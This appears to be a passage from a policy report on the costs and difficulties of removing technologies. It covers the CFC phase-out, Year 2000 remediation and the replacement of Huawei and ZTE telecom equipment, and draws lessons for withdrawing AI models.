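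Forecasts of the cost of removing a technology often come out too high because they tend to leave out solutions that nobody looks for until a deadline forces them to. But the error is not regular enough to justify discounting every estimate by a fixed amount. Finding cheap solutions also depended on having time. CFC users had more than eight years between the signing of the treaty and the 1996 deadline, and for most of that period they knew the limits would tighten. An emergency withdrawal would not give users that time.

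### Essential uses and the price of an inhaler

The parties expected some users to miss the deadline. In 1992 they agreed to exempt a use as essential if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments had to apply for a stated quantity for a stated period, show that they were limiting emissions, and show that stockpiled or recycled CFCs could not meet the need. The technical panels examined each application before the parties voted. Exemptions therefore came up for review regularly, and their holders had to justify keeping them.

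Asthma inhalers accounted for most of the exempted CFCs. A metered-dose inhaler uses a liquefied gas as a propellant to push a precise dose of medicine into the lungs. Changing the propellant can alter droplet size and how the drug dissolves, so companies had to redesign the valves, reformulate the medicines and repeat clinical trials. The first salbutamol (also called albuterol) inhaler with an HFC propellant reached patients in the mid-1990s, but the United States allowed sales of the CFC version until the end of 2008, almost thirteen years after the general ban. The last countries with exemptions gave them up in the mid-2010s.

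American patients paid for part of the change, because the old inhalers were available as cheap generics while patents protected the new ones. *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban* (Jena et al., 2015) used insurance claims to follow privately insured people with asthma. Their average payment for an albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, and was still $21.00 at the end of 2010. Inhaler use fell slightly, but the study found no rise in hospital admissions or emergency visits for asthma. It could not show what happened to uninsured people, who faced the full price and had more reason to ration their medicine.

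Regulators made sure that a medically adequate substitute was on sale before they withdrew the old product, but not that it cost about the same.

The US Navy kept a stockpile of CFC-113 for some uses where it was hard to replace. *MIL-STD-1330D(SH) Appendix E* (1996), part of a standard for cleaning oxygen equipment on ships, still listed CFC-113 as the preferred cleaner for gauges and instruments in the year production ended. Naval units could draw it from a "mission critical reserve" or from shipyard stocks, but only with authorisation. A reserve gives users time to find a substitute without keeping a factory open, and they have a reason to look for one because the reserve shrinks with use.

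### Smuggling in the 1990s

The ban applied to newly made CFCs, so drivers could keep using cars whose air conditioners needed them. In 1996, tens of millions of American cars still had such air conditioners, and converting one could cost several hundred dollars. Owners wanted CFCs for repairs, but the only legal supplies were stockpiles and recycled material. Developing countries could still make CFCs until 2010, and Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline, was also still making them.

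A federal excise tax on CFCs widened the gap between legal and illegal prices. It rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. Garages bought CFC-12 in 30-pound cylinders, so by 1995 a smuggler avoided about $160 of tax on each one, on top of any profit from scarcity. Some importers labelled new gas as recycled, which customs officers could not easily disprove because the two are chemically the same. Others declared a cargo to be in transit to Latin America and sold it in Florida. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs as the most valuable contraband after illegal drugs. Estimates of the illegal American trade in the mid-1990s reached 10,000 tonnes a year or more.

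Smuggling slowed the phase-out by keeping CFCs cheaper than they would otherwise have been, which hurt honest recyclers and gave car owners less reason to convert. Smuggling declined as prosecutors pursued importers, the cars that used CFCs wore out, and foreign donors paid to close Russia's plants at the end of 2000. Later deadlines for poor countries had helped persuade them to join the treaty, but also allowed smugglers to buy CFCs there.

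### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses, and official reports showed production close to zero. Scientists could check these reports independently, because CFC-11 survives in the air for about half a century and stations around the world measure it. With no new production, its concentration should have fallen a little faster each year as old foam and equipment released less.

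In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Shifting winds and faster demolition of old buildings could each have explained some of this. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a new source in the north, and air reaching a station in Hawaii carried extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, and thought unreported production was the most likely cause.

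Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with wind models, to work out where each pulse of polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This growth accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile visited Chinese foam makers, who said openly that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

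China's government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 level. In NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's scientists agreed that large reductions had followed the discovery. They could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because estimates of leakage from old products are too uncertain and the monitoring network has too many gaps. Some of the CFC-12 in the air may have come from the same illegal production.

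Atmospheric measurements revealed the offence about six years after it began, while the reporting system that supplies the treaty's official figures missed it. Scientists could trace the source because two stations happened to lie downwind. They might have missed a source in much of Africa or South America. In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations in regions that lack them and measures against illegal trade, but failed to agree on either. Anyone enforcing an AI ban will have less evidence to work with, because a copied model running on someone's own computer releases nothing that a distant station could measure.

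### Substitutes that had to be removed too

HCFCs made the early phase-out much easier, but they still destroy some ozone. The parties added them to the list in 1992, while companies were still installing them, and are only now completing their removal. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2016 consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year because they were replacing the earlier chemicals and air conditioning was spreading, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

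In 2016 the parties met in Kigali and agreed to phase down HFCs too. Industrial countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, while a few hot or oil-producing countries have until 2047. World HFC consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the year after. Some uses in aviation fire suppression still lack a fully viable alternative, and inhalers are again among the harder cases. Inhaler makers who spent years replacing CFC propellants with HFCs now have to replace the HFCs and repeat the safety tests.

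The Navy's oxygen cleaners went through a longer sequence. A later version of *MIL-STD-1330D(SH) Appendix E* sets out four solvents in order:

| Solvent | Ozone depletion potential | Production ended |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 1996 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 2003 |
| HCFC-225 | 0.03 | 2015 |
| HFE-7100 | 0 | No date under the treaty |

HFE-7100 is one of the PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals", and its original maker, 3M, decided in 2022 to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. Each change in the series reduced the damage to ozone and was probably worth making, but it also required new tests, new procedures and, eventually, a search for another replacement.

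Chemists knew in the 1980s that HCFCs contained chlorine and that HFCs trapped heat, and nobody concealed these faults. The parties to the treaty judged the ozone hole more urgent and used the substitutes that were available. That decision was defensible, but they did not set an end date for HFCs when companies began to build factories for them. A temporary substitute with no end date acquires its own customers and suppliers.

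### What remains

The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but much of the gas they had already made is still around. *NASA and NOAA Rank the 2025 Antarctic Ozone Hole* notes that banned chemicals persist in building insulation and landfills and leak out slowly. The treaty stopped production but never required owners to hand over old refrigerators or remove insulation from their walls. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 countries draw up inventories of used or unwanted gases and plans to collect and dispose of them. If countries had compiled these inventories decades earlier, when much of the equipment was still in service, they could have recovered far more.

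Factories also still make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, including the HFCs. The treaty leaves these out of its limits. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the material would escape and that production would decline. Instead, typically 3.6 per cent escapes, and feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to the study's figures as reported by the trade publication Refindustry. If that continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 state in 2073, seven years later than if emissions were as low as the negotiators had assumed. The feedstock exemption had no expiry date, unlike the inhaler exemption, which manufacturers had to reapply for and which ended.

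The 2022 assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to 1980 levels by about 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The panel's next full report is due at the end of 2026. This year's Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather. It would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. Industrial countries ended ordinary production of CFCs a little over eight years after signing the treaty, about seventy years before the Antarctic ozone layer is expected to recover.

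## The Year 2000 date problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way software handled dates. Organisations repaired most of the affected computers in place, but the case is still relevant to removal because of the search that came before the repairs. In the second half of the 1990s, governments and companies had to find the programs, machines and data feeds that used dates, work out what would stop if they failed, and decide what to fix first. Nobody has organised a larger search for hidden software dependencies. An organisation ordered to stop using an AI model would have to start with a similar search, probably at shorter notice.

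### Two digits for the year

Programmers began writing years with two digits, such as 65 for 1965, when computer memory was very expensive. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem) traces the habit to the 1950s and 1960s, when programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines. But many owners kept the software. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, notes that many government systems were by then 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented.

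Suppose a pension office's program finds a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965:

- in 1999, 99 − 65 = 34
- in 2000, 00 − 65 = −65

Someone born in 1965 turned 35 in 2000, but a program that subtracted two-digit years would calculate 00 minus 65 and get −65. Depending on how it was written, the program might reject the record, stop, or drop the minus sign and start paying the 35-year-old a pension. Sorting also went wrong, because 00 comes before 99 and the newest record would look like the oldest.

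### Expansion, windowing and replacement

The most thorough repair was to expand the year field from two digits to four, so that 65 became 1965. This took a lot of work because many old programs found data by its position in the record. If a record held the date 651231 in characters 21 to 26 and a payment from character 27, the expanded date would extend to character 28. An unconverted program would then read the day of the month as the first two digits of the payment. Programmers had to change the stored records and every program that read them. They also had to either convert the files they sent elsewhere or translate them on the way.

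Even careful organisations sometimes missed a dependency between programs. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of what federal agencies had learned, describes a case in software that tracked nuclear material at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site. One part of the software began labelling files with four-digit years, but the program that transferred the files was still written for two-digit years. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they fixed the fault.

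Windowing was quicker because programmers could leave the stored two-digit years unchanged and add a rule that guessed the century from a pivot year. With a pivot of 20, the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The pension program would now calculate 2000 − 1965 = 35. But on 1 January 2020 it would read the current year as 1920 and calculate 1920 − 1965 = −45. Programs that handled future dates would fail earlier, so a five-year licence issued in 2015 would appear to have expired in 1920.

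Because two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, a later pivot kept a program working for longer but made it misread more earlier dates. With a pivot of 50, the program would work until the end of 2049, but it would read a 1945 birth year as 2045. Organisations that chose different pivots also risked misreading one another's data, since 30 could mean 1930 in one system and 2030 in another.

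An estimated 80 per cent of the computers repaired in 1999 relied on windowing, according to O'Gara (2020), which draws on a report in New Scientist. Dylan Mulvin of the London School of Economics called windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it postponed the problem. That seems harsh for a program due to be scrapped in 2005, though the programmers of the 1960s had also expected their work to be scrapped before its dates caused problems.

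Replacement meant buying or writing a new system. This removed the old code, but it could be expensive and finish late. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), mentions Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores that spent $10 million on new tills and other hardware. The company then filed for bankruptcy, blaming slow sales and the unexpected Year 2000 costs. The District of Columbia replaced its financial system late in 1999 and was still struggling to get it fully working the following year.

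Some organisations set their clocks back. Weekdays and leap years follow the same pattern after a shift of 28 years, so a machine set to 1972 could run normally as long as someone corrected the dates it printed. According to the Senate Special Committee, most repairs outside the United States were temporary rollbacks like this, and their owners still had to make a permanent repair.

### What happened in 2020

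A few systems failed, or nearly failed, when the year changed to 2020. Splunk, a program that companies use to search their computers' activity logs, accepted two-digit years only up to 19. Its maker warned in *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* that unpatched copies would stop recognising such dates on 1 January. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) recounts that a wrestling game, WWE 2K20, stopped working at midnight and that its developers issued a fix within 24 hours. The game was a few months old, so if it contained a date window, someone had either written a new one or reused old code.

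The best-known failure, in parking meters, may have been unrelated to windowing. On 1 January 2020, meters supplied by Flowbird stopped taking cards in New York and dozens of other American cities. New York's transport department blamed an "established end date" that Flowbird had never updated, according to CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* (2020). Flowbird blamed an anti-fraud setting. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020), an article from a security company, treats the connection with the old date fault as unproven.

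Flowbird had a fix ready almost immediately, but crews had to take it to the meters. NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020) reports that two days later, with electricians working 12-hour shifts, crews had repaired just over 1,750 of about 14,000 meters. A stop order for AI that runs inside separate devices could also be slow to carry out, because crews might have to go to each device.

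### Five phases and an inventory

GAO's guide divided the work into five phases:

1. **Awareness.** Senior managers learn what the fault could do, appoint someone to run the programme and agree on a strategy.
2. **Assessment.** Staff list every system, judge what its failure would do to the agency's work, and rank the repairs.
3. **Renovation.** Programmers convert, replace or retire each system.
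4. **Validation.** Testers check each repaired system alone and then together with the others.
5. **Implementation.** The agency puts the repaired systems into service, often beside some that still await repair.

The guide's timetable had a fixed deadline, so renovation had to finish by the middle of 1998 to leave enough time for testing. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies had completed their assessment, and the other 12 accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected cost.

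The delay arose partly because agencies did not know what they owned. John Koskinen, chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told GAO that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology until the date problem forced it to compile one. The Defense Department could not say how many of its systems were mission-critical, meaning essential to its core work. A register of AI systems would spare a modern agency part of this search.

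Agencies lacked the time and staff to repair everything, so GAO told them to rank their systems by what depended on them. They had to convert or replace mission-critical systems, were advised to do the same for those that supported important functions, and could defer marginal ones. They also had to consider when each system would first fail. A program that calculated five-year loans would have to handle dates in 2000 as early as 1995, long before a program that only printed the current date. Managers from each part of the agency had to help rank the systems, because a programmer could see that a system used dates but might not know which payments would stop without it.

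GAO also asked agencies to map how their main tasks depended on their systems. The Defense Department did this with a method it called "thin line" analysis. Analysts started with a military mission and followed the information it needed from system to system. The department treated every system on that path as critical and included it in a test of the whole chain. A hospital could likewise look for where it relies on AI by following a patient from admission to discharge, which might reveal models missing from its list of software licences.

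### Code nobody could read, and chips nobody could reach

Programmers write and edit source code, which another program translates into instructions for the machine. Some organisations had lost the source code and kept only the translated version, which still ran but was very hard to change. GAO's guide told agencies to record these systems as non-repairable, along with those that lacked documentation. Agencies usually replaced or retired them.

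Embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps, medical instruments and other equipment, caused the greatest alarm. Owners often couldn't inspect the software, and in many cases could repair it only by replacing the device. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee, so the earlier forecasts were at least 2,000 times too high. Many devices contained a clock but did nothing important with the date.

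Some dependencies lay outside the organisation. An agency could repair all its own programs and still receive files full of bad dates from a bank, a state government or a supplier. GAO therefore told agencies to contact everyone with whom they exchanged data. Agencies also had to write bridges, which converted between two-digit and four-digit years, and filters to catch dates that made no sense. They needed plans in case data didn't arrive or was wrong when it did.

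Suppliers were at first reluctant to discuss their products. They feared lawsuits if an assurance proved wrong, and worried that cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law. In October 1998 Congress gave limited legal protection to companies that shared Year 2000 information in good faith. Telephone and electricity companies then became more willing to exchange test results and repair methods.

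### Testing took more than the repairs

GAO expected testing to last more than a year and to use over half of an agency's Year 2000 resources. Changing a date field might take a programmer minutes, but the change could disrupt any other program that used the same data. Testers checked single programs first, then groups of related programs, then complete systems, and finally ran each system on real data. They had to test current dates as well as future ones, since a repair could easily break something that had worked before.

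Much of this testing needed a separate set of computers, because moving the clock forward on a live payroll system might make it pay people early or delete records as out of date. GAO also warned that formal tests usually find only 80 to 90 per cent of software errors, and that the rest are discovered in use. It wanted final testing finished by the autumn of 1999, so that programmers had some time to correct the errors the tests had missed.

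Each agency needed a contingency plan for the faults that remained, to keep its essential work going by hand, through a contractor or on another system. Agencies had to write these plans for systems they had already repaired as well as for those whose repairs were late.

Agencies reported rapid progress once senior managers took charge. The share of mission-critical systems they said could handle the new dates rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later pointed out that a finite problem with a fixed deadline was much simpler to manage than a changing one such as computer security. An emergency order to withdraw an AI system might allow days for work that took these agencies more than two years.

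### Retired programmers and the bill

Many of the oldest programs were written in COBOL, the main language of business computing in the 1960s and 1970s. Fewer programmers knew it by the 1990s, and many who did had retired, so companies hired some of them back. The federal government let agencies re-employ retired staff for Year 2000 work without the usual cut in pay or military pension. It also allowed bonuses of 10 per cent of salary, or up to 25 per cent with special approval, for groups of programmers and engineers who were likely to leave.

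The Treasury Department told GAO that such incentives had largely solved the tax service's staffing problem. OMB gave much of the credit to new commercial tools that automated part of the search and repair. AI agents can now do far more of that work. Tools could find a date field in old code, but it helped to have someone who remembered why a program treated 99 as a special value.

No common method existed for counting the cost. Many organisations simply allowed a dollar for each line of code they had to check, repair and test. The Senate Special Committee collected these estimates:

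| Spending by | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States, public and private | about $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
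| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

The federal figure is the most reliable because agencies had to report their spending every quarter. It was more than three times the government's February 1997 forecast of $2.3 billion, which GAO cited in testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. Estimates for the whole economy differ by a factor of two, partly because nobody could separate repairs from improvements. A company that bought new computers in 1998 instead of 2001 might count the whole price as a Year 2000 cost, even though it would have spent most of the money anyway.

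### What failed

The Senate Special Committee compiled a list of failures from dozens of countries, though it could not verify each one or prove that the date had caused it. Most were small. Slot machines in Delaware shut down, the tills at a Godiva chocolate shop in New York stopped working for three hours, and a water company in Ohio mistakenly threatened to cut off 3,000 customers.

A few failures were more serious. An American spy-satellite ground station stopped processing data shortly after midnight Greenwich time and did not return to full operation until 3 January. Wind-shear alarms, which warn pilots of sudden changes in the wind, failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have been dangerous in bad weather. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January. A fault at a Ukrainian nuclear power station reportedly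 cut its output by 45 per cent.

Data partners caused trouble, as GAO had expected. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. Most of the claims came from healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors sent the claims back, so the error delayed payment but did not spread.

Some repairs caused new problems. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government pages of the Milwaukee phone book after software it had updated for 2000 filled them with errors. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended to fix the date problem delayed water and refuse bills for 20,000 customers by a month.

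### Was the spending necessary?

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had predicted in 1999 that little would happen. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepted that organisations should repair mission-critical systems in advance, especially those that had to run without interruption. For most others he recommended "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only after they broke. He concluded that most of the money had been wasted, including much of Australia's spending, officially estimated at A$12 billion.

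His main evidence was that people who had prepared little fared about as well as those who had prepared a great deal. Italy's official Year 2000 committee did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. That November, a British advisory body told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no serious disruption, and neither did thousands of unprepared schools and small businesses in the English-speaking world.

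Quiggin also thought there had been no warning signs in 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur that year, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Since he knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, he expected none to fail in 2000, even without further repairs. But agencies following GAO's guide had ranked their systems partly by when they would first fail, so those due to fail in 1999 should have been among the first repaired. The lack of known critical failures in 1999 was therefore weak evidence about systems that nobody had yet repaired.

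He had a persuasive explanation for overspending. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if nothing went wrong and might lose a job or a lawsuit if something did. A manager who repaired everything could claim credit for a trouble-free new year whether or not the repairs were needed. Officials deciding whether an AI system is safe to leave running will face similar incentives unless they also bear the losses from switching it off.

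Defenders of the spending have several replies. The Senate Special Committee's first argument is that countries which started late could use tools, test results and corrected software that others had already paid for. Multinational companies had also repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Quiggin objected that this help could not have replaced the device-by-device checks that officials said were essential, and asked why Australia had not waited and used other countries' work too. His objection is a good argument against checking microwave ovens and fax machines. It is weaker for packaged software, because a supplier that had corrected its product for American customers could send the same correction to Italy. Not every country could have waited, either, because some had to make the corrections first.

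Late starters may also have done more than outsiders noticed. The committee thought that foreign governments and companies had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, and that others had got by with extra staff and manual procedures. The United States also had more to repair, because it had about a quarter of the world's computers and its systems were unusually interconnected. Quiggin found it plausible that very poor countries had less to repair because they were less computerised, but thought this explanation absurd for Italy. He added that if the usual account of the fault was right, countries with older computers should have suffered more.

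Poor reporting makes the comparison harder. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to admit their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had found failures in many of them. The committee listed courthouse system failures in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari that accidentally erased its 1999 data. It also listed malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of France's small businesses, compared with computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which had prepared more. The two figures cover different kinds of firm, so they are only weak evidence that preparation helped.

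The evidence shows that fears about embedded chips were greatly exaggerated, and that fix on failure worked for most small businesses, whose owners could put up with a day of wrong invoices. It cannot show what would have happened to a large bank, tax office or benefits agency that made no repairs, because there is no good example of one that tried. Italy doesn't provide one, since it repaired critical systems. The absence of disasters in repaired systems also cannot prove that the repairs prevented any.

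Twenty-five years later, Quiggin still argued in a blog post, *Y2K*, that the wider effort had been excessive, but he agreed with critics that fixing systems such as satellite navigation had been important. One person who replied had worked on medical laboratory software and remembered finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients. The two sides disagree mainly about how many systems were critical and how much of the money was spent on the rest. Agencies could have helped resolve this by publishing the faults their tests found and what each would have done if left unfixed. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis.

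## Telecom networks: Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Britain's copper phone lines

Governments objected to Huawei and ZTE themselves, so phone companies could not comply with the orders by fixing the equipment in place, the way programmers could fix most Year 2000 faults. They had to take working equipment off their masts and install another manufacturer's while their customers went on making calls.

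In October 2012 the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives published a report on its year-long inquiry into Huawei and ZTE. The committee warned that the Chinese state could use the companies' equipment to spy on American networks or disrupt them, though the public version of the report contained no proof that either company had done so. It recommended that federal agencies and their contractors keep the equipment out of their systems, but it could only urge private companies to buy elsewhere.

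The biggest American carriers already avoided Huawei. Small rural carriers kept buying from it, mainly because it was cheap. A company with a few thousand customers spread over several counties earns little from each mast, and Huawei often quoted a fifth or more below its European rivals. It also gave careful attention to orders that larger suppliers considered too small. Many of these carriers received rural subsidies from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, so until the FCC stopped this in November 2019, federal money helped pay for equipment that a congressional committee had warned against.

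Many rural carriers had yet to build their 4G networks in 2012. A ban then, with a subsidy to cover the price difference, would probably have cost far less than removal did later. Instead, carriers that heeded the warning had to pay more than those that ignored it. American companies now have similar reasons to choose cheap Chinese AI models. Two House committee chairs compared these models with Huawei's equipment in a November 2026 report.

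### A $5 billion job with $1.9 billion

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, required the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. That September the FCC published the carriers' cost estimates, which totalled about $1.8 billion, and in December Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. The estimates came mainly from carriers that received rural subsidies, and Congress then opened the programme to more companies. When carriers had to submit detailed applications, the FCC accepted $4.98 billion in costs as reasonable.

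The FCC approved the applications in July 2022 and scaled down the payments. Each carrier with two million customers or fewer could claim 39.5 per cent of its approved costs, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026). This group included all of the 86 participants except Level 3 Communications, which at first got nothing.

For example, a hypothetical carrier with 50 masts and 10,000 customers would need new radios on every mast and a new core, the central equipment that connects calls and keeps track of customers' phones.

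| | Full cost | What 39.5 per cent pays for |
|---|---|---|
| New core | $2 million | $2 million |
| Masts at $160,000 each | $8 million for 50 | $1.92 million for 12 |
| Total | $10 million | $3.95 million, with $30,000 left over |

The carrier is $6.05 million short. If each customer pays $50 a month, that is slightly more than the carrier's annual revenue. A bank has little reason to lend the money, because the new equipment will do much the same job as the old and bring in few new customers.

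The carrier also can't convert 12 masts and wait, because the other 38 still need the old core. It would have to run two cores, keep two sets of spare parts and make calls pass between the two systems as people drive around. Most of the network would still be Huawei's, so the security risk would remain. The programme also gave a carrier one year from approval to claim its first payment, and that payment started another one-year deadline for finishing everything. A carrier that began with partial funding was therefore committing to a deadline it could not meet.

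The same money could have paid to convert about two-fifths of the networks completely. Equal shares were fairer to the carriers, but they left conversions across the country half finished or hardly started. In 2024 the FCC's chair warned Congress that some carriers might shut down all or part of their networks, which were the only ones in some rural areas. An order from the FCC (2023) extended the deadlines for five carriers, including Viaero Wireless, which serves rural Colorado and needed another extension in 2026.

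Congress closed the funding gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow $3.08 billion from the Treasury. In April 2025, two years and nine months after approving the applications, the FCC raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100 per cent of their approved costs. Level 3 got what was left, which covered 29.79 per cent of its costs, and has until May 2027 to finish.

The FCC auctioned radio frequencies to repay the loan. The sale raised about $3.5 billion in June 2026, of which up to $3.3 billion will go to the Treasury (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out*). Although no new tax was needed, the public is still paying for the removal, because the government could otherwise have used that money for something else.

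### What was left in 2026

The first payment from the new money went out on 8 May 2025, and the smaller carriers had a year from then to finish. Five weeks after that deadline, the FCC told Congress in its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) that carriers had certified 53 of their 126 applications (42 per cent) as complete. The FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, about 30 per cent of the expected total, though claims lag behind the work because carriers have months to submit their invoices.

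Counting applications gives an uneven measure of progress, because one company, Viaero, has 22 of the 73 unfinished applications (30 per cent).

Carriers that have not finished must report to the FCC every 90 days. They mentioned trouble getting equipment in about 35 per cent of the latest 80 updates, up from 17 per cent in the previous report to Congress in December 2025. Mentions of labour shortages rose from 9 to 15 per cent, and mentions of bad weather rose from 4 to 15 per cent. About 11 per cent of the updates mentioned difficulty with permits or access to sites. Conditions may have worsened less than these figures suggest, because carriers stop reporting once they finish, leaving a growing share of harder projects. Carriers that needed an extension also had to show that the delay was not their fault, which gave them a reason to mention every outside problem.

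The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order issued a week before the deadline, gave 27 participants with 65 applications between them up to six more months. The FCC based 13 of the extensions on late supplies, seven on permits, three on weather and two on difficulty getting into customers' homes. The other two went to carriers whose payments the FCC had put on hold, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that this happened during audits.

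Some carriers were held up by only a few pieces of equipment. Advantage Cellular had removed all its Chinese equipment and needed three more items, which it expected to install within days of their arrival, but their delivery date had slipped from February to mid-May. Viaero told the FCC that a crew cannot start work at a site until every part is there, so one missing antenna can disrupt the schedule for several masts. Pine Telephone received a router its supplier had specified, but it did not work with the rest of the network. The replacement would take until the end of May, and ten weeks of tuning could begin only after that.

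Carriers were also competing with richer buyers for equipment and workers. Viaero blamed data centres and other AI construction for a shortage of power distribution units, and WorldCell Solutions could not get servers because of a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Tower crews were scarce because large carriers and federally funded broadband projects wanted them at the same time, and new crews could not be trained by May, even with money from Congress.

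Permits could take longer than the period the law allowed. Union Telephone, which has 115 sites on federal, tribal or other public land, told the FCC that federal and tribal permits typically take 15 months and that some had taken 30 or even 51. It added that federal permits often limit work to three months of the year or less. In Alaska, TelAlaska has to send equipment on barges that run from about May to September. Pine Belt Cellular couldn't work on one mast until autumn because migratory birds had nested on it.

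The FCC said in May that it expected to grant no further extensions. In June it gave four more rural carriers extensions of three to six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. In September the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) granted extensions to four carriers that had already received one in May. One of them, NfinityLink, now has until 8 March 2027. It had received defective power equipment, lost six weeks to a ransomware attack and then faced a wait of up to a year for core equipment because data-centre builders were buying it.

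Most of the other smaller carriers had an extended deadline of 8 November 2026. The next report to Congress, due in mid-December, should show how many met it. Even if they all did, the work took more than four years from approval, while the law allowed one year from the first payment.

### Keeping the service running during the swap

A carrier cannot shut down its network while it replaces equipment, because someone may need to call an ambulance and, in remote areas, may have no other network to use. Most carriers build the new network beside the old one and move customers across in stages. They need space on the mast for two sets of antennas, or a crew that can swap them quickly, and they have to test the new signal before relying on it. Nemont Telephone, a rural cooperative, planned to finish its tower work in June 2026 and then spend up to five months measuring coverage by car, adjusting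 the network and connecting it to the 911 emergency service.

Gogo, which provides internet access to business aircraft from masts on the ground, told the FCC that its old and new networks cannot run at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country over at once. First it must test the new system in flight, get approval from the aviation regulator and update its customers' equipment. None of this could begin until a supplier delivered software that was many months late. The FCC moved Gogo's deadline to November. Aircraft owners who had already fitted new equipment for a faster service due on 1 May also had to wait, according to AIN's *fcc gives classic goto atg six month reprieve* (2026).

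The order of work can also depend on customers. Point Broadband had Huawei equipment in 1,500 customers' homes and could not remove the Huawei routers in its own buildings until it had replaced every box that relied on them. It hired extra contractors and offered round-the-clock support, but it could not force customers to let workers in. Hotwire Communications, whose project covered tens of thousands of homes, emailed, texted, phoned and knocked on doors, but still could not reach some customers.

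Some carriers removed their old equipment before the new equipment was ready. Flat Wireless told the FCC that it had destroyed all its Huawei equipment but could not finish the replacement network while its payments were on hold. The FCC treats early removal as progress because it ends the security risk, but customers may disagree if their coverage is worse in the meantime. An order to stop using an AI model could create the same conflict between ending a risk and maintaining a service, because the quickest way to end the risk is to switch the model off before anything else can do its work.

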